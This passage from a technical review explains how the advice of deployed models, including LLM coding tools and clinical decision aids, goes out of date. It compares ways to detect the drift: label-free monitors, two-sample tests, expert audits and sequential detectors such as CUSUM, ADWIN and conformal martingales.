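These cases confirm that the behaviour exists, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is, because Liu and colleagues discarded every case without a deprecated call. They take a rate from a 2025 study by Wang and co-workers, in which 37.4 per cent of the calls GPT-3.5 generated were deprecated. That study covered the same 145 replacements, so the rate is probably much lower in ordinary code, where most functions are not deprecated.

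Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, tested whether models can use a changed library when the prompt describes the change. They collected 270 changes that Python libraries released after December 2023 and asked 11 models with earlier training cutoffs to write code that used them. With a short description of the change, 74.6 per cent of the answers tried to use the new version, and 42.6 per cent of those ran. With full documentation, the figures rose to 92.9 and 66.4 per cent. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all answers that both tried the new version and ran, roughly 32 per cent with the description and 62 per cent with the documentation. When the models also had to reason step by step and check their own code, about 74 per cent of the answers that tried the new version ran.

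Outdated knowledge explains only some of the remaining failures. Ashik and colleagues found errors unrelated to the change in 47.9 per cent of the code that was written for the new version but failed to run. They didn't test unchanged functions, so it isn't clear how often these models would have failed anyway. None of the models is recent, so current coding assistants probably do better.

The right function to call can depend on which version of a library a project uses. A program tied to an old version may need the old call, just as a review of a 2015 decision needs the guideline in force at the time. Ashik and colleagues cite results from *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), a benchmark that specifies the library version. Leading models succeeded in only 48 to 51 per cent of cases. In one of the benchmark's examples, a coding assistant failed to choose the right function for the specified version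 even though it could search the internet.

### From test questions to practice

All three medical benchmarks score answers against guidelines, which are expert judgments. A perfect score on TempoMed-Bench would show that the model agreed completely with the committees that wrote the guidelines. If a later trial overturns one of their recommendations, as NICE-SUGAR did with strict blood glucose control, an answer that was scored as correct will turn out to have been wrong.

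The scores also count every revision equally, so a slight weakening of a recommendation for a rare disease counts as much as a new dose for a common drug. To estimate harm to patients, a hospital would need to know how often its doctors ask about each topic and what happens when the answer is wrong.

Questions in a hospital will usually be less tidy than the test questions. A doctor may describe a patient without mentioning the guideline that has changed, and the chart may omit the detail the new advice depends on. Wu and colleagues trained three models until they could tell every current recommendation from its outdated counterpart, but the models still made mistakes when the same advice appeared in a clinical scenario. ChronoEvo supplies the relevant evidence in advance, so it does not test whether a system can find the right guideline, choose the version that applies to a patient or stay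 current over years of use.

None of the benchmarks measures how practising doctors would do on the same questions, although many doctors also take time to adopt new evidence. They also don't measure what people do with a wrong answer. A programmer who calls a removed function gets an error message when the code runs, but a doctor who follows superseded advice may get no warning, because many patients would have recovered or died under either treatment. NICE-SUGAR needed thousands of patients to detect the difference.

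## What monitoring can detect without new expert judgments

A hospital may not be able to tell from patients' results that its model gives outdated advice. It could ask doctors to judge a sample of new cases without seeing the model's output, but that takes expert time. Patients' files and the model's outputs arrive every day at no extra cost, so many monitoring systems use only these. Such systems can detect many changes in the cases, but they cannot detect a change in the experts' rule that doesn't change the cases.

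### Why a change in the rule alone leaves no trace

Suppose a monitor receives n files and the model's output for each, computes a number T from them, and raises an alarm if T exceeds a threshold. Suppose also that there are two cases in which the files have the same distribution but the doctors follow different rules, P₁(E | X) and P₂(E | X).

1. The model has not changed, and each output depends only on the file. The files and outputs taken together therefore have the same distribution in both worlds.
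2. T depends only on the files and outputs, so it also has the same distribution in both worlds.
3. The probability that T exceeds the threshold is therefore the same in both worlds.

If doctors change their practice but the distribution of cases stays the same, a monitor without new expert judgments detects the drift only at its false-alarm rate. If that rate is 5 per cent, it raises an alarm in 5 per cent of monitoring windows whether or not the doctors have changed their practice. Collecting more data without expert judgments or using a better statistic does not improve detection.

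In the emergency department example, a monitor of the model's inputs and outputs would have missed the harmful change and raised an alarm about the harmless one. When doctors began to send stable low-oxygen patients home, these patients still made up 20 per cent of all patients and the model still recommended admitting them, but its agreement with the doctors fell from 90 to 84 per cent. When the lung clinic closed, the share of these patients doubled, but agreement stayed at 90 per cent.

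The proof assumes that the inputs stay the same. A change in practice may eventually alter them, because patients whom doctors send home may come back sicker, and doctors who adopt a new guideline may order different tests, which appear in the file. A monitor can detect these side effects, but in the data they may look just like a change in the patients.

Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, illustrated the argument with an experiment on 1.37 million loans from the American lender Lending Club. A simple model trained on loans from 2008 predicted which later borrowers would default, and four monitors compared each later year with 2008. Solozobov then reversed the recorded outcomes of 3 per cent of the loans from 2009, rising to 25 per cent of those from 2013 onwards. None of the monitors' readings changed. Because the monitors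 never received the outcomes, the experiment only checks that no labels had leaked into the software and adds no evidence to the proof.

### What detectors advertised as label-free assume

Several methods are nevertheless meant to detect concept drift without labels. Each requires an additional assumption, and some define concept drift more broadly than a change in P(E | X).

In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) count any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels as concept drift, but acknowledge that without labels they can detect only changes that also affect the input distribution, P(X). Their algorithm divides the training data, a reference set from the same period and the new data into batches. It measures the distance from each training batch to a reference batch and to a new batch, then tests whether the two distances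 differ on average. To study the effect of batch size, they changed the means, variances or correlations of simulated inputs. The method therefore detects covariate shift, and it detects a change in the experts' rule only if the input distribution changes at the same time.

Tan and colleagues also consider a company that once used labels to identify which past windows contained drift and now wants to stop paying for labels. A detector can learn from those windows what the inputs looked like during a drift, but this helps only if future drifts affect the inputs in the same way.

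*Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues, 2025) describes its two detectors as agnostic to the type of drift. One of them, CFPT, uses the monitored model to label the new data and keeps only its most confident labels. It trains a second model for five rounds on the old data, then for five more on the newly labeled data. If the second model's scores in the two phases differ by more than a threshold, CFPT recommends retraining.

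In a test on locating devices from radio signals, the two detectors detected drift with F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.94. The drift came from positions that were absent from the training data and had different signals, so the inputs changed too. If the operator had only renumbered the old positions, the signals would have stayed the same, the monitored model would have given them the same labels with the same confidence, and CFPT's score would not have changed. The claim to handle every type of drift is therefore too broad.

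Solozobov describes another approach, by Amoukou and colleagues (2024), which trains a second model to estimate the first model's errors, so that monitoring can ignore harmless shifts. This assumes that the first model still makes errors on the same kinds of input as before. The estimated error depends only on the file, so the proof applies to it too.

In *CHEXSTRAY*, Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022) monitor a model that reads chest X-rays by comparing image features, patient details and model outputs with a reference set. They report that their combined measure agreed with the model's actual performance across a set of simulated drifts. They explicitly assume that the relationship between image and diagnosis is fixed, but their own data may not satisfy this assumption. The test period begins in January 2014, and early that year the Spanish hospital that supplied the images began to switch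 from labels extracted by software to labels assigned by radiologists. If the radiologists applied different standards from the software, measured performance could change even if the X-rays did not.

### How a two-sample test works

Most monitors of inputs use some form of two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of cases could plausibly come from the same distribution:

1. Choose a reference window, such as files from the training period that the builders held back from training.
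2. Choose a current window, such as last month's files.
3. Compute a statistic that measures how far apart the two sets are.
4. Find the threshold that this statistic would exceed in only 5 per cent of comparisons if nothing had changed. Some statistics have a formula for this. For others, a program can shuffle the files between the two windows many times and recompute the statistic each time, which is called a permutation test.
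5. Raise an alarm if the statistic exceeds the threshold.

Monitoring results depend heavily on the reference window. If the hospital compares January with the whole of last year, it will get an alarm every winter, so the previous January may be a better reference. An old reference also becomes less useful as changes accumulate. Solozobov's monitors compared every year with 2008, and their combined rating was "critical" from 2011 onwards because the borrowers had changed so much. When Solozobov added artificial noise to the inputs, the combined score rose in only one of the ten years, although individual readings still responded.

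The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one numerical feature at a time. For every value z, it takes the share of cases at or below z in each window, F_old(z) and F_new(z), and finds the largest gap:

D = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

If 30 per cent of the old patients and 22 per cent of the new ones are under 40, and no other age cutoff gives a larger gap, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D is 0.08. With 1,000 patients in each window, the 5 per cent threshold is about 0.061, so the test raises an alarm.

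A file with 50 features needs 50 such tests. If the features were independent and nothing had changed, at least one test would raise a false alarm in 92 per cent of months. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent significance level by the number of tests, so each test uses a level of 0.1 per cent. But separate tests miss changes in how features combine. Suppose half of each month's patients are elderly and half have low oxygen, and the two used to be unrelated. If only elderly patients now have low oxygen, neither feature's own distribution has changed.

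Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features at once. It uses a similarity function, often exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical files and close to 0 for very different ones. The estimate is

MMD² = (average similarity within the old window) + (average similarity within the new window) − 2 × (average similarity between the windows)

If these averages are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.55, MMD² is 0.08. A permutation test supplies the threshold. The main drawback is the computation, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of files. Tan and colleagues reduce it by using batches. Comparing 5,000 old files with 5,000 new ones all at once involves 25 million pairs across the two windows, but 50 batches, each with 100 files from each window, involve 500,000.

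A third kind of test reuses the classifier that separates old files from new ones to estimate importance weights. The hospital trains it on half of the files and tests it on the rest. If nothing has changed, it will be right about half the time, and with 1,000 test files, its accuracy would exceed roughly 52.6 per cent by chance in only 5 per cent of cases. When the care home opened and type B patients went from 10 to 50 per cent of arrivals, the best possible rule would have been to label type B files "new" and type A files "old", which is right 70 per cent of the time. Staff can also rank files by how confidently the classifier labels them "new", and use the ranking to find typical examples of the change.

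Finally, a monitor can check for changes in the model's outputs instead of its inputs, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the predicted probabilities or a chi-squared test on the number of recommendations of each kind. These tests do not react to a new file format that leaves the predictions unchanged, but they also miss input changes that leave the overall mix of outputs the same.

### The comparison in *Failing Loudly*

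Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these approaches on two standard image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs. They simulated shifts by adding noise, rotating images, removing some images of one class or making tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. The table shows the share of simulated shifts that each method detected, by the number of new images available:

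| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on each pixel | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on the model's output probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Chi-squared on the model's decisions | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Classifier for old and new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| MMD on raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | – |
| MMD on features from an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |

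The test on output probabilities did best overall, and anyone who runs a classifier already has those probabilities. Reducing them to a decision discarded much of the information. The classifier trained to tell old images from new ones did poorly with few images, probably in part because it needs half of them for training. Rabanser and colleagues did not run MMD on 10,000 images because it required too much computation.

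Detection rates varied widely by type of shift. With 1,000 images, the test on output probabilities detected 97 per cent of the strongest rotations and similar distortions, but only 40 per cent of cases where some images of one class were missing and 10 per cent of those with slight noise.

A later method tests for changes in concepts that people can name. According to *Failing Conceptually* (2021), it matched or exceeded the detection accuracy of tests on model outputs in every comparison, and it also identified which concepts had changed most. The ranking in *Failing Loudly* dates from 2018 and is based on images, so it may not hold for newer methods or other kinds of data. Tests on individual fields may work better on a hospital file with a few dozen meaningful fields than on an image with hundreds of pixels.

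Some of the shifts that Rabanser and colleagues detected did no harm. In one experiment, a model learned to recognise objects photographed from one range of angles and then received photographs from the opposite range. The tests detected the change, but the model's accuracy did not fall. The tests even found a significant difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, where the sixes lean slightly further to the right in the training set.

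### Significant changes that do not matter

A significant result means that the two windows probably differ, but the difference can be tiny. For two windows of n cases each, the 5 per cent threshold of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is about 1.36 × √(2/n), which falls to about 0.006 when each window has 100,000 cases.

The care home example shows how little this can mean for a model's errors. The model's error rate is 18 points higher for type B patients than for type A, so each additional percentage point of type B patients adds 0.18 points to its overall error rate. For a yes-or-no feature, D is simply the change in the share. The table gives the smallest rise in type B patients that crosses the threshold, and its effect on an error rate that starts at 3.8 per cent:

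| Cases per window | 5% threshold for D | Smallest rise that raises an alarm | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 19 points | 3.5 points |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 6.1 points | 1.1 points |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.6 points | 0.1 points |
| 13.5 million | 0.0005 | 0.05 points | 0.01 points |

A small clinic could miss a near doubling of its error rate, while a national system would get alarms about changes too small to matter.

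*A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues, 2022) describes the monitoring of three deployed models that forecast how much of each product a shop will sell, with up to about 13.5 million combinations of product and location. During March 2022, every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test they reported was highly significant, yet the forecasts remained about as accurate as before. On 20 March, for example, the distribution of one model's forecasts differed from its training distribution by D = 0.065. That was almost 20 times the threshold of 0.0033 for a data set of that size, but Eck and colleagues judged the change too small to matter for the business.

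The study was meant to find a signal that predicts a loss of accuracy, but no model lost accuracy, so it could not show whether any of the measures would have predicted a loss. The longest of the three periods was also less than a month. The results are good evidence that significance tests raise too many alarms at this scale, but they do not show that drift measures are useless.

Monitoring can measure the size of a change instead of its statistical significance. Eck and colleagues also computed the Bhattacharyya coefficient, ∫√(p(x)q(x))dx, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that do not overlap. It varied much less from day to day than the p-values did. Soin and colleagues also found p-values noisy and used the test statistics instead.

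A fixed cut-off can detect drift too late. Many companies use the population stability index, Σ(qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ/pᵢ), where pᵢ and qᵢ are the old and new shares of cases in group i, and treat a value above 0.2 as drift. In the care home example, the index reaches 0.2 only when type B patients make up about 27 per cent of arrivals. By then the error rate has risen from 3.8 to 6.9 per cent.

The hospital could instead base the alarm on how much additional error it is willing to accept. If that is one percentage point, the alarm should sound when the share of type B patients has risen by 5.6 points, however many patients the windows contain. This calculation requires a known error rate for each type of patient and an unchanged rule, so it works only for covariate shift.

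Even when monitoring detects a large change, it does not identify the cause. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, gives the example of a sudden drop in visits to a website by younger users. A marketing campaign aimed at older customers might have temporarily changed the mix of visitors, in which case the company can wait. A competitor's sale might have changed how younger users behave, so the model needs retraining. A change in the data format might also have corrupted the records, so the company has to repair its software. The statistical alarm is the same in all three cases, and engineers need error logs and the marketing calendar to distinguish them.

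Leest and colleagues also point out that failures often affect only a small group of cases and do not show up in overall figures. A hospital can run its tests separately for each ward or age group, though every additional test makes the correction for multiple testing stricter.

### Estimating agreement without labels

Some methods try to estimate the model's accuracy directly. The simplest uses the model's confidence. If a model outputs an admission probability of 0.9 and its probabilities are well calibrated, its recommendation to admit should match the doctor's decision 90 per cent of the time. The estimated agreement over a month is then the average confidence:

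(1/n) Σ max(h(xᵢ), 1 − h(xᵢ))

In a common variant, the builders set a confidence threshold on old cases with known decisions so that the share of cases above it equals the model's rate of agreement with the experts. If agreement was 90 per cent, 90 per cent of the old cases lie above the threshold. If only 82 per cent of this month's cases do, estimated agreement for this month is 82 per cent.

Both methods assume that predictions made with a given confidence are still right as often as before. The emergency department's model outputs either 0.9 or 0.1, so its average confidence is always 90 per cent. This correctly estimates agreement after the lung clinic closed. The estimate would still be 90 per cent after the influenza epidemic and after the introduction of home monitoring, although actual agreement fell to 83 and 84 per cent respectively.

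A model's confidence can become inaccurate even when the doctors' rule has not changed. Suppose the care home model gives every recommendation a confidence of 96.2 per cent, which matches its average error rate of 3.8 per cent on the old mix of patients. When type B patients rise to half of arrivals, the confidence stays at 96.2 per cent while actual agreement falls to 89 per cent, because the model was calibrated over all patients together but not within each type. Solozobov cites Kivimäki and co-workers (2024), who found that confidence can approximate accuracy but that calibration breaks down under severe drift.

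Another approach is to compare two models trained on the same task. When they disagree on a yes-or-no decision, exactly one of them differs from the doctor. Their error rates therefore add up to at least the share of cases on which they disagree. If they disagree on 6 per cent of cases, their average error rate is at least 3 per cent, whatever rule the doctors now follow.

Disagreement between two models sets a lower limit on their error but no upper limit, because both may be wrong about the same cases. For example, two models trained on records from before the NICE-SUGAR trial would probably both recommend strict blood sugar control. Solozobov lists disagreement between models as a possible sign of concept drift. But if the models are fixed, their disagreement depends only on the inputs, so by Solozobov's own argument about label-free monitoring, it can't reveal concept drift when P(X)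 stays the same. Rising disagreement is more useful as a sign that cases have moved into regions where the training records left the right output uncertain.

### Missing and late inputs in four clinical systems

Operational signals, such as the share of empty input fields and how late the data arrive, come from the software around the model. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers, lists missing values, wrong formats and data processing faults among the causes of failure in use. A monitor can count such problems as soon as the model makes a prediction.

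Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, studied whether they also give early warning of a loss of accuracy. The study covers four systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation, each over 18 to 24 months and between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. Nobody retrained the models or changed their alert thresholds during that time. Kopanitsa compared their performance before deployment with the first six months of use and with the period after that:

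| System | What it predicts | Usual delay before the outcome is known | Area under the curve | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Transfer to intensive care | 1–3 days | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 |
| B | Sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 |
| C | A diagnosis in specialist clinics | 2–8 weeks | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 |
| D | An adverse outcome after a scan | 7–30 days | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 |

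A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. In its later period, System A had a slope of 0.71 and an intercept of −0.36 on the log-odds scale. If both come from the same fitted line, a predicted risk of 80 per cent corresponded to an actual risk of about 65 per cent.

In Systems A and B, calibration clearly degraded before ranking did. Their calibration slopes fell by 0.13 in the first six months, while the area under the curve fell by only 0.01. A hospital that monitored only how well the models ranked patients would have noticed the problem late. System D fits poorly with Kopanitsa's conclusion that calibration consistently degraded first. Its area under the curve fell by 0.03 in the first six months, when its slope was still 0.95, and it ended with the largest loss of ranking ability and the best slope of the four.

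Measuring calibration requires outcomes, so this result does not help a hospital that is still waiting for them. The more relevant finding is that, in all four systems, the calibration slope tended to be lower in periods when more input fields were missing. The standardised coefficients ranged from −0.42 in System A to −0.21 in System D. Late data showed a similar association in every system except C, where it could have been due to chance. The coefficients for changes in patient demographics were between −0.03 and −0.06, and none was distinguishable from zero.

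In Systems A and B, missing data increased most for recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and unfinished forms. For an imitation model, such gaps would turn recorded information into hidden context. If a blood pressure reading reaches the file an hour late, the doctor may already have read it at the bedside, but the model won't have it.

The evidence that these signals precede the decline is weaker than the evidence that they accompany it. Missing data and miscalibration both increased gradually, and two gradual trends will correlate even if neither causes the other. Kopanitsa related the signals to performance one and two periods later and reports that the order held whichever system was left out, but the paper gives no coefficients for these delayed effects. Treatment prompted by an alert might also have prevented some of the predicted outcomes, making a model look miscalibrated.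 Kopanitsa discusses this possibility but did not model it.

The study has a single author and covers four anonymous systems in one organisation, so outsiders cannot check which software or working practices changed. Other hospitals may have more reliable data feeds, or may lose accuracy for other reasons. All four systems predict diagnoses or outcomes, so the study does not show whether missing and late inputs would give early warning of falling agreement with experts.

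## Monitoring with fresh expert judgments

To find out whether doctors have begun to decide the same cases differently, the hospital has to ask them what they would decide now and compare their answers with the model's. The standard way to do this is an audit:

1. Every week, software picks a fixed number of new patients at random.
2. A doctor decides about each of them without seeing the model's recommendation.
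3. The hospital tracks the share of cases in which the doctor and the model agree.

If staff choose the cases, they will tend to pick the strange ones, and agreement will look lower than it is. The doctor giving the fresh judgment also needs the usual information, because someone who judges from the file alone cannot see how ill the patient looks and may disagree with the treating doctor only for that reason. The simplest arrangement is for the treating doctor to enter a decision before the recommendation appears.

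### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose agreement used to be 90 per cent and the hospital wants to know if it has fallen to 85. It accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall. For a one-sided test, the number of cases is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.05]² ≈ 252

The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve for 5 per cent and 80 per cent. With 250 cases, the hospital raises an alarm if the doctors agree with the model in 217 or fewer.

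The number of cases needed depends heavily on the size of the fall. About 70 are enough to detect a fall from 90 to 80 per cent, but detecting a fall to 88 per cent takes almost 1,500. The formula treats the old 90 per cent as exactly known. If that figure comes from an earlier audit, each of the two audits needs about 540 cases.

An audit can detect a change with fewer cases if it focuses on the patients affected. When the hospital began to send some low-oxygen patients home with a monitor, overall agreement fell from 90 to 84 per cent, which takes about 180 random cases to detect. Among low-oxygen patients, agreement fell from 90 to 60 per cent, and 14 cases from that group would have been enough. But the hospital would have had to suspect in advance that agreement had fallen in that group. If it audits some groups more heavily than others, it must also weight the results to match the real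 patient mix before it reports an overall figure.

### Overrides and complaints

Many organisations count how often users override the model, or wait for complaints. These signals take no extra work to collect, but they are a biased substitute for an audit because doctors have already seen the recommendation when they decide. Suppose doctors would disagree with the model in 10 per cent of cases but accept one recommendation in ten without thinking. They then override 9 per cent. Suppose disagreement later rises to 16 per cent of cases, but doctors now accept 45 per cent of recommendations without thinking. They then override 8.8 per cent, so the override rate falls slightly even though real disagreement has risen by more than half.

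The number of complaints is not an estimate of the error rate, because people complain only when they notice a mistake and think it worth reporting. Someone whose post a moderation model removes will often protest, but a post that the model wrongly leaves up may bother nobody enough to report it. Still, Davis and colleagues point out that users may notice a tool is failing before performance monitoring detects it, and may find a tool useless even while its measured accuracy holds up. A burst of complaints is therefore a good reason to audit more cases that week.

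### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

The 5 per cent risk of a false alarm applies to a single test. If nothing changes, a hospital that runs a new audit every month and tests each at the 5 per cent level has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Adding each month's cases to all the earlier ones makes false alarms accumulate more slowly, because the tests overlap, but each new test is still another chance for the running average to cross the alarm threshold.

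Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated yes-or-no data whose true average never changed. An ordinary confidence bound set to a 10 per cent error rate stayed within that rate when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed beforehand. When they rechecked it as data came in, up to 1,000 cases, the share of runs with a false alarm quickly rose above 10 per cent.

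The Bonferroni correction can also cover repeated tests, for example by allowing a 2.5 per cent chance of a false alarm on the first test and halving the allowance for each later one. By the tenth test the allowance is about 0.005 per cent, so only a very large change would trigger an alarm. Reducing the allowance more slowly helps, but Podkopaev and Ramdas found that this still gave looser bounds than methods designed for continuous monitoring.

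### CUSUM, DDM and ADWIN

The oldest of the common sequential detectors is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for quality control in factories. Let dₜ be the number of disagreements in week t. The detector keeps a running score:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + dₜ − k)

It raises an alarm when S reaches a limit, h. The reference value k is usually halfway between the normal number of disagreements and the number the hospital wants to detect. In ordinary weeks the score falls back towards zero but never below it, so earlier weeks with few disagreements cannot hide a later problem.

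Suppose the hospital audits 40 patients a week. At 90 per cent agreement it expects 4 disagreements, and at 85 per cent it expects 6, so k = 5. It sets h = 6. In this invented series, doctors start sending stable low-oxygen patients home after week 6:

| Week | Disagreements among 40 cases | CUSUM score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 |
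| 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 8 | 7 | 3 |
| 9 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 |
| 11 | 7 | 7 (alarm) |

An ordinary test needs 8 disagreements out of 40 for significance, and no single week had that many. The score was last at zero in week 6, which is a reasonable estimate of when the change began. With these settings, CUSUM takes an average of about six weeks, or 240 cases, to detect a fall to 85 per cent, and raises a false alarm about once in 90 weeks.

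The Page–Hinkley test uses the average disagreement rate so far when the normal rate is unknown. It computes mₜ = Σ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ − a) over the first t judgments, where xᵢ is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise, x̄ᵢ is the average of the first i values, and a is a small allowance. It raises an alarm when mₜ exceeds its lowest earlier value by more than a set limit.

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which João Gama and co-workers published in 2004, tracks the model's overall error rate pᵢ after i cases and its standard deviation, sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i). It remembers the values p_min and s_min from the moment when pᵢ + sᵢ was lowest. It then applies two limits:

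- Warning: pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 2 s_min
- Drift: pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 3 s_min

After a warning, DDM starts storing cases, and if it then signals drift, it trains a new model on them. DDM can be slow to signal drift because pᵢ averages over the whole history, so old cases keep it low after disagreement rises. If the hospital has audited 400 cases with 10 per cent disagreement, the warning limit is 13 per cent and the drift limit is 14.5 per cent. When disagreement then rises to 16 per cent, the warning comes after about 150 more cases, but the drift signal takes more than 500.

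ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, discards old cases instead. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced it in 2007. It keeps a window of the latest n results and tries many ways of splitting it into an older part with n₀ cases and a newer part with n₁. If the two average error rates differ by more than

ε = √[ln(4n/δ) / 2m], where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

it drops the older part. The window therefore grows while nothing changes and shrinks after a change. The term ln(4n/δ) allows for the many splits, and δ limits the risk of a false cut at each step. This caution is expensive for a small audit. With 500 cases on each side and δ = 0.05, the averages must differ by 15 points. To react to a difference of about 5 points, ADWIN needs 5,000 cases on each side, which is nearly five years of auditing 40 patients a week. (A version that uses the variance of the results needs fewer.) It suits a card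 company with thousands of labelled payments a day much better than a hospital that pays for each label with a doctor's time.

### Tests that are valid at every look

CUSUM will raise a false alarm sooner or later if it runs long enough. Other methods limit the chance of ever raising one, however often the hospital looks. The simplest to understand is a bet. Start with one unit of money and bet, case by case, that the model disagrees with the doctors more often than some rate m. After each case, multiply the money by

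1 + λ(z − m)

where z is 1 for a disagreement and 0 for an agreement, and λ is the size of the bet. With m = 0.10 and λ = 2/3, a disagreement multiplies the money by 1.6 and an agreement by 0.933. If the true rate is 10 per cent, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the game is fair. (A process like this, whose expected next value equals its present one, is called a martingale.) Ville's inequality, from 1939, says that the money in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. An alarm at 20 units therefore has a false-alarm risk of at most 5 per cent over the whole life of the model.

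Podkopaev and Ramdas turn such bets into a confidence sequence, a range for the error rate that is valid at all times at once. Its lower end is the smallest m against which the bet has not yet reached its limit. Their monitor works as follows:

1. From old labelled cases, compute an upper bound U on the model's normal error rate.
2. Choose a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points, below which a rise doesn't matter.
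3. After each new label, update the lower bound L on the current error rate.
4. Raise an alarm if L exceeds U plus the tolerance.

The method makes no assumption about the kind of shift, and labels can arrive late or in batches. It also ignores harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested several distortions of handwritten digit images. Only moving the digit within the frame consistently raised the error by more than the tolerance, although it arguably looked like the mildest distortion to a human.

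The tolerance should be chosen carefully, because it is added to a margin that already allows for uncertainty about the old error rate. With 1,000 old cases, U was about 2.5 points above the measured rate in one of their simulations. For a hospital with 10 per cent disagreement and a tolerance of 5 points, L would have to exceed 17.5 per cent to trigger an alarm. The home-monitoring change, which raised disagreement to 16 per cent, would almost certainly never trigger one.

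A long quiet period also delays detection. In the invented series above, a bet that starts in week 1 falls to 0.05 units by week 6 and recovers to only 1.4 by week 11. A bet that starts in week 7 reaches 31 by week 11 and would have raised an alarm in the same week as CUSUM. Since nobody knows the right week to start in advance, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of them does. This weakens the guarantee, because a false alarm will eventually occur. With weekly starts and a 5 per cent risk for each test, the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 weeks.

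Later work builds on the same framework. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also monitors the average error since deployment and uses Podkopaev and Ramdas's method as its benchmark. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a different detector to the problem and finds that the expected detection delay is shorter when the error rises more.

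### Weighted conformal martingales

A conformal test martingale is a betting test that uses ranks instead of error rates. It gives each labelled case a strangeness score, such as the distance between the model's prediction and the label, and computes the share of earlier cases that were stranger. If nothing has changed, a new case is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so bets on its rank make no profit on average. If new cases keep landing among the strangest, the winnings grow large, which is evidence of a change.

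The plain martingale also reacts to harmless changes in the inputs. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adds importance weights to the ranking, so that a mild covariate shift alone is unlikely to raise an alarm. A separate martingale monitors only the inputs. If only the weighted martingale raises an alarm, the diagnosis is concept drift. If both do, the diagnosis is a covariate shift too extreme for the weights to correct.

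They compared detection speed on three data sets with a change in the relation between inputs and labels. The table shows the average number of labelled cases before the alarm:

| Data | Weighted martingale, at most 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, same guarantee | Weighted martingale, on average 20,000 cases to a false alarm | Podkopaev and Ramdas's detector, same guarantee |
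|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The martingale detected changes more than three times as fast under the stricter guarantee, but it lost most of that advantage under the weaker one and had none for bicycle hire. The models predicted quantities rather than expert decisions, so the detection delays are only a rough guide for a hospital.

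Podkopaev and Ramdas had reached the opposite conclusion about plain conformal martingales. In their simulations, the martingales often missed harmful shifts that began soon after deployment, and they behaved much the same under slow harmless drift as under slow harmful drift. Part of the disagreement probably arises because their martingales began with no old cases or only 100, which left little to compare new cases with, while Prinster and colleagues set aside a third of the data for that purpose. The two methods also test for different things. A martingale alarm means that the scores no longer follow the old pattern, and a hospital still has to check whether the model's mistakes have risen above the level the hospital can accept.

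The diagnosis can be wrong if the patient mix and the doctors' rule change together, because both martingales may raise an alarm and the hospital would attribute it only to the change in patients. In the first four versions of the paper, Prinster and colleagues also claimed incorrectly that the weighted ranks are always independent when nothing unexpected has happened. In the fifth, they give a counterexample with three observations and add the missing condition. They note that the condition holds for the covariate-shift monitor they tested, so the error doesn't affect those results.

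### Have the experts changed, or the cases?

An anchor set gives a more direct answer. The hospital keeps a fixed set of old cases and has current doctors judge them again, as researchers did with the old Gleason slides. It then compares three disagreement rates for the unchanged model.

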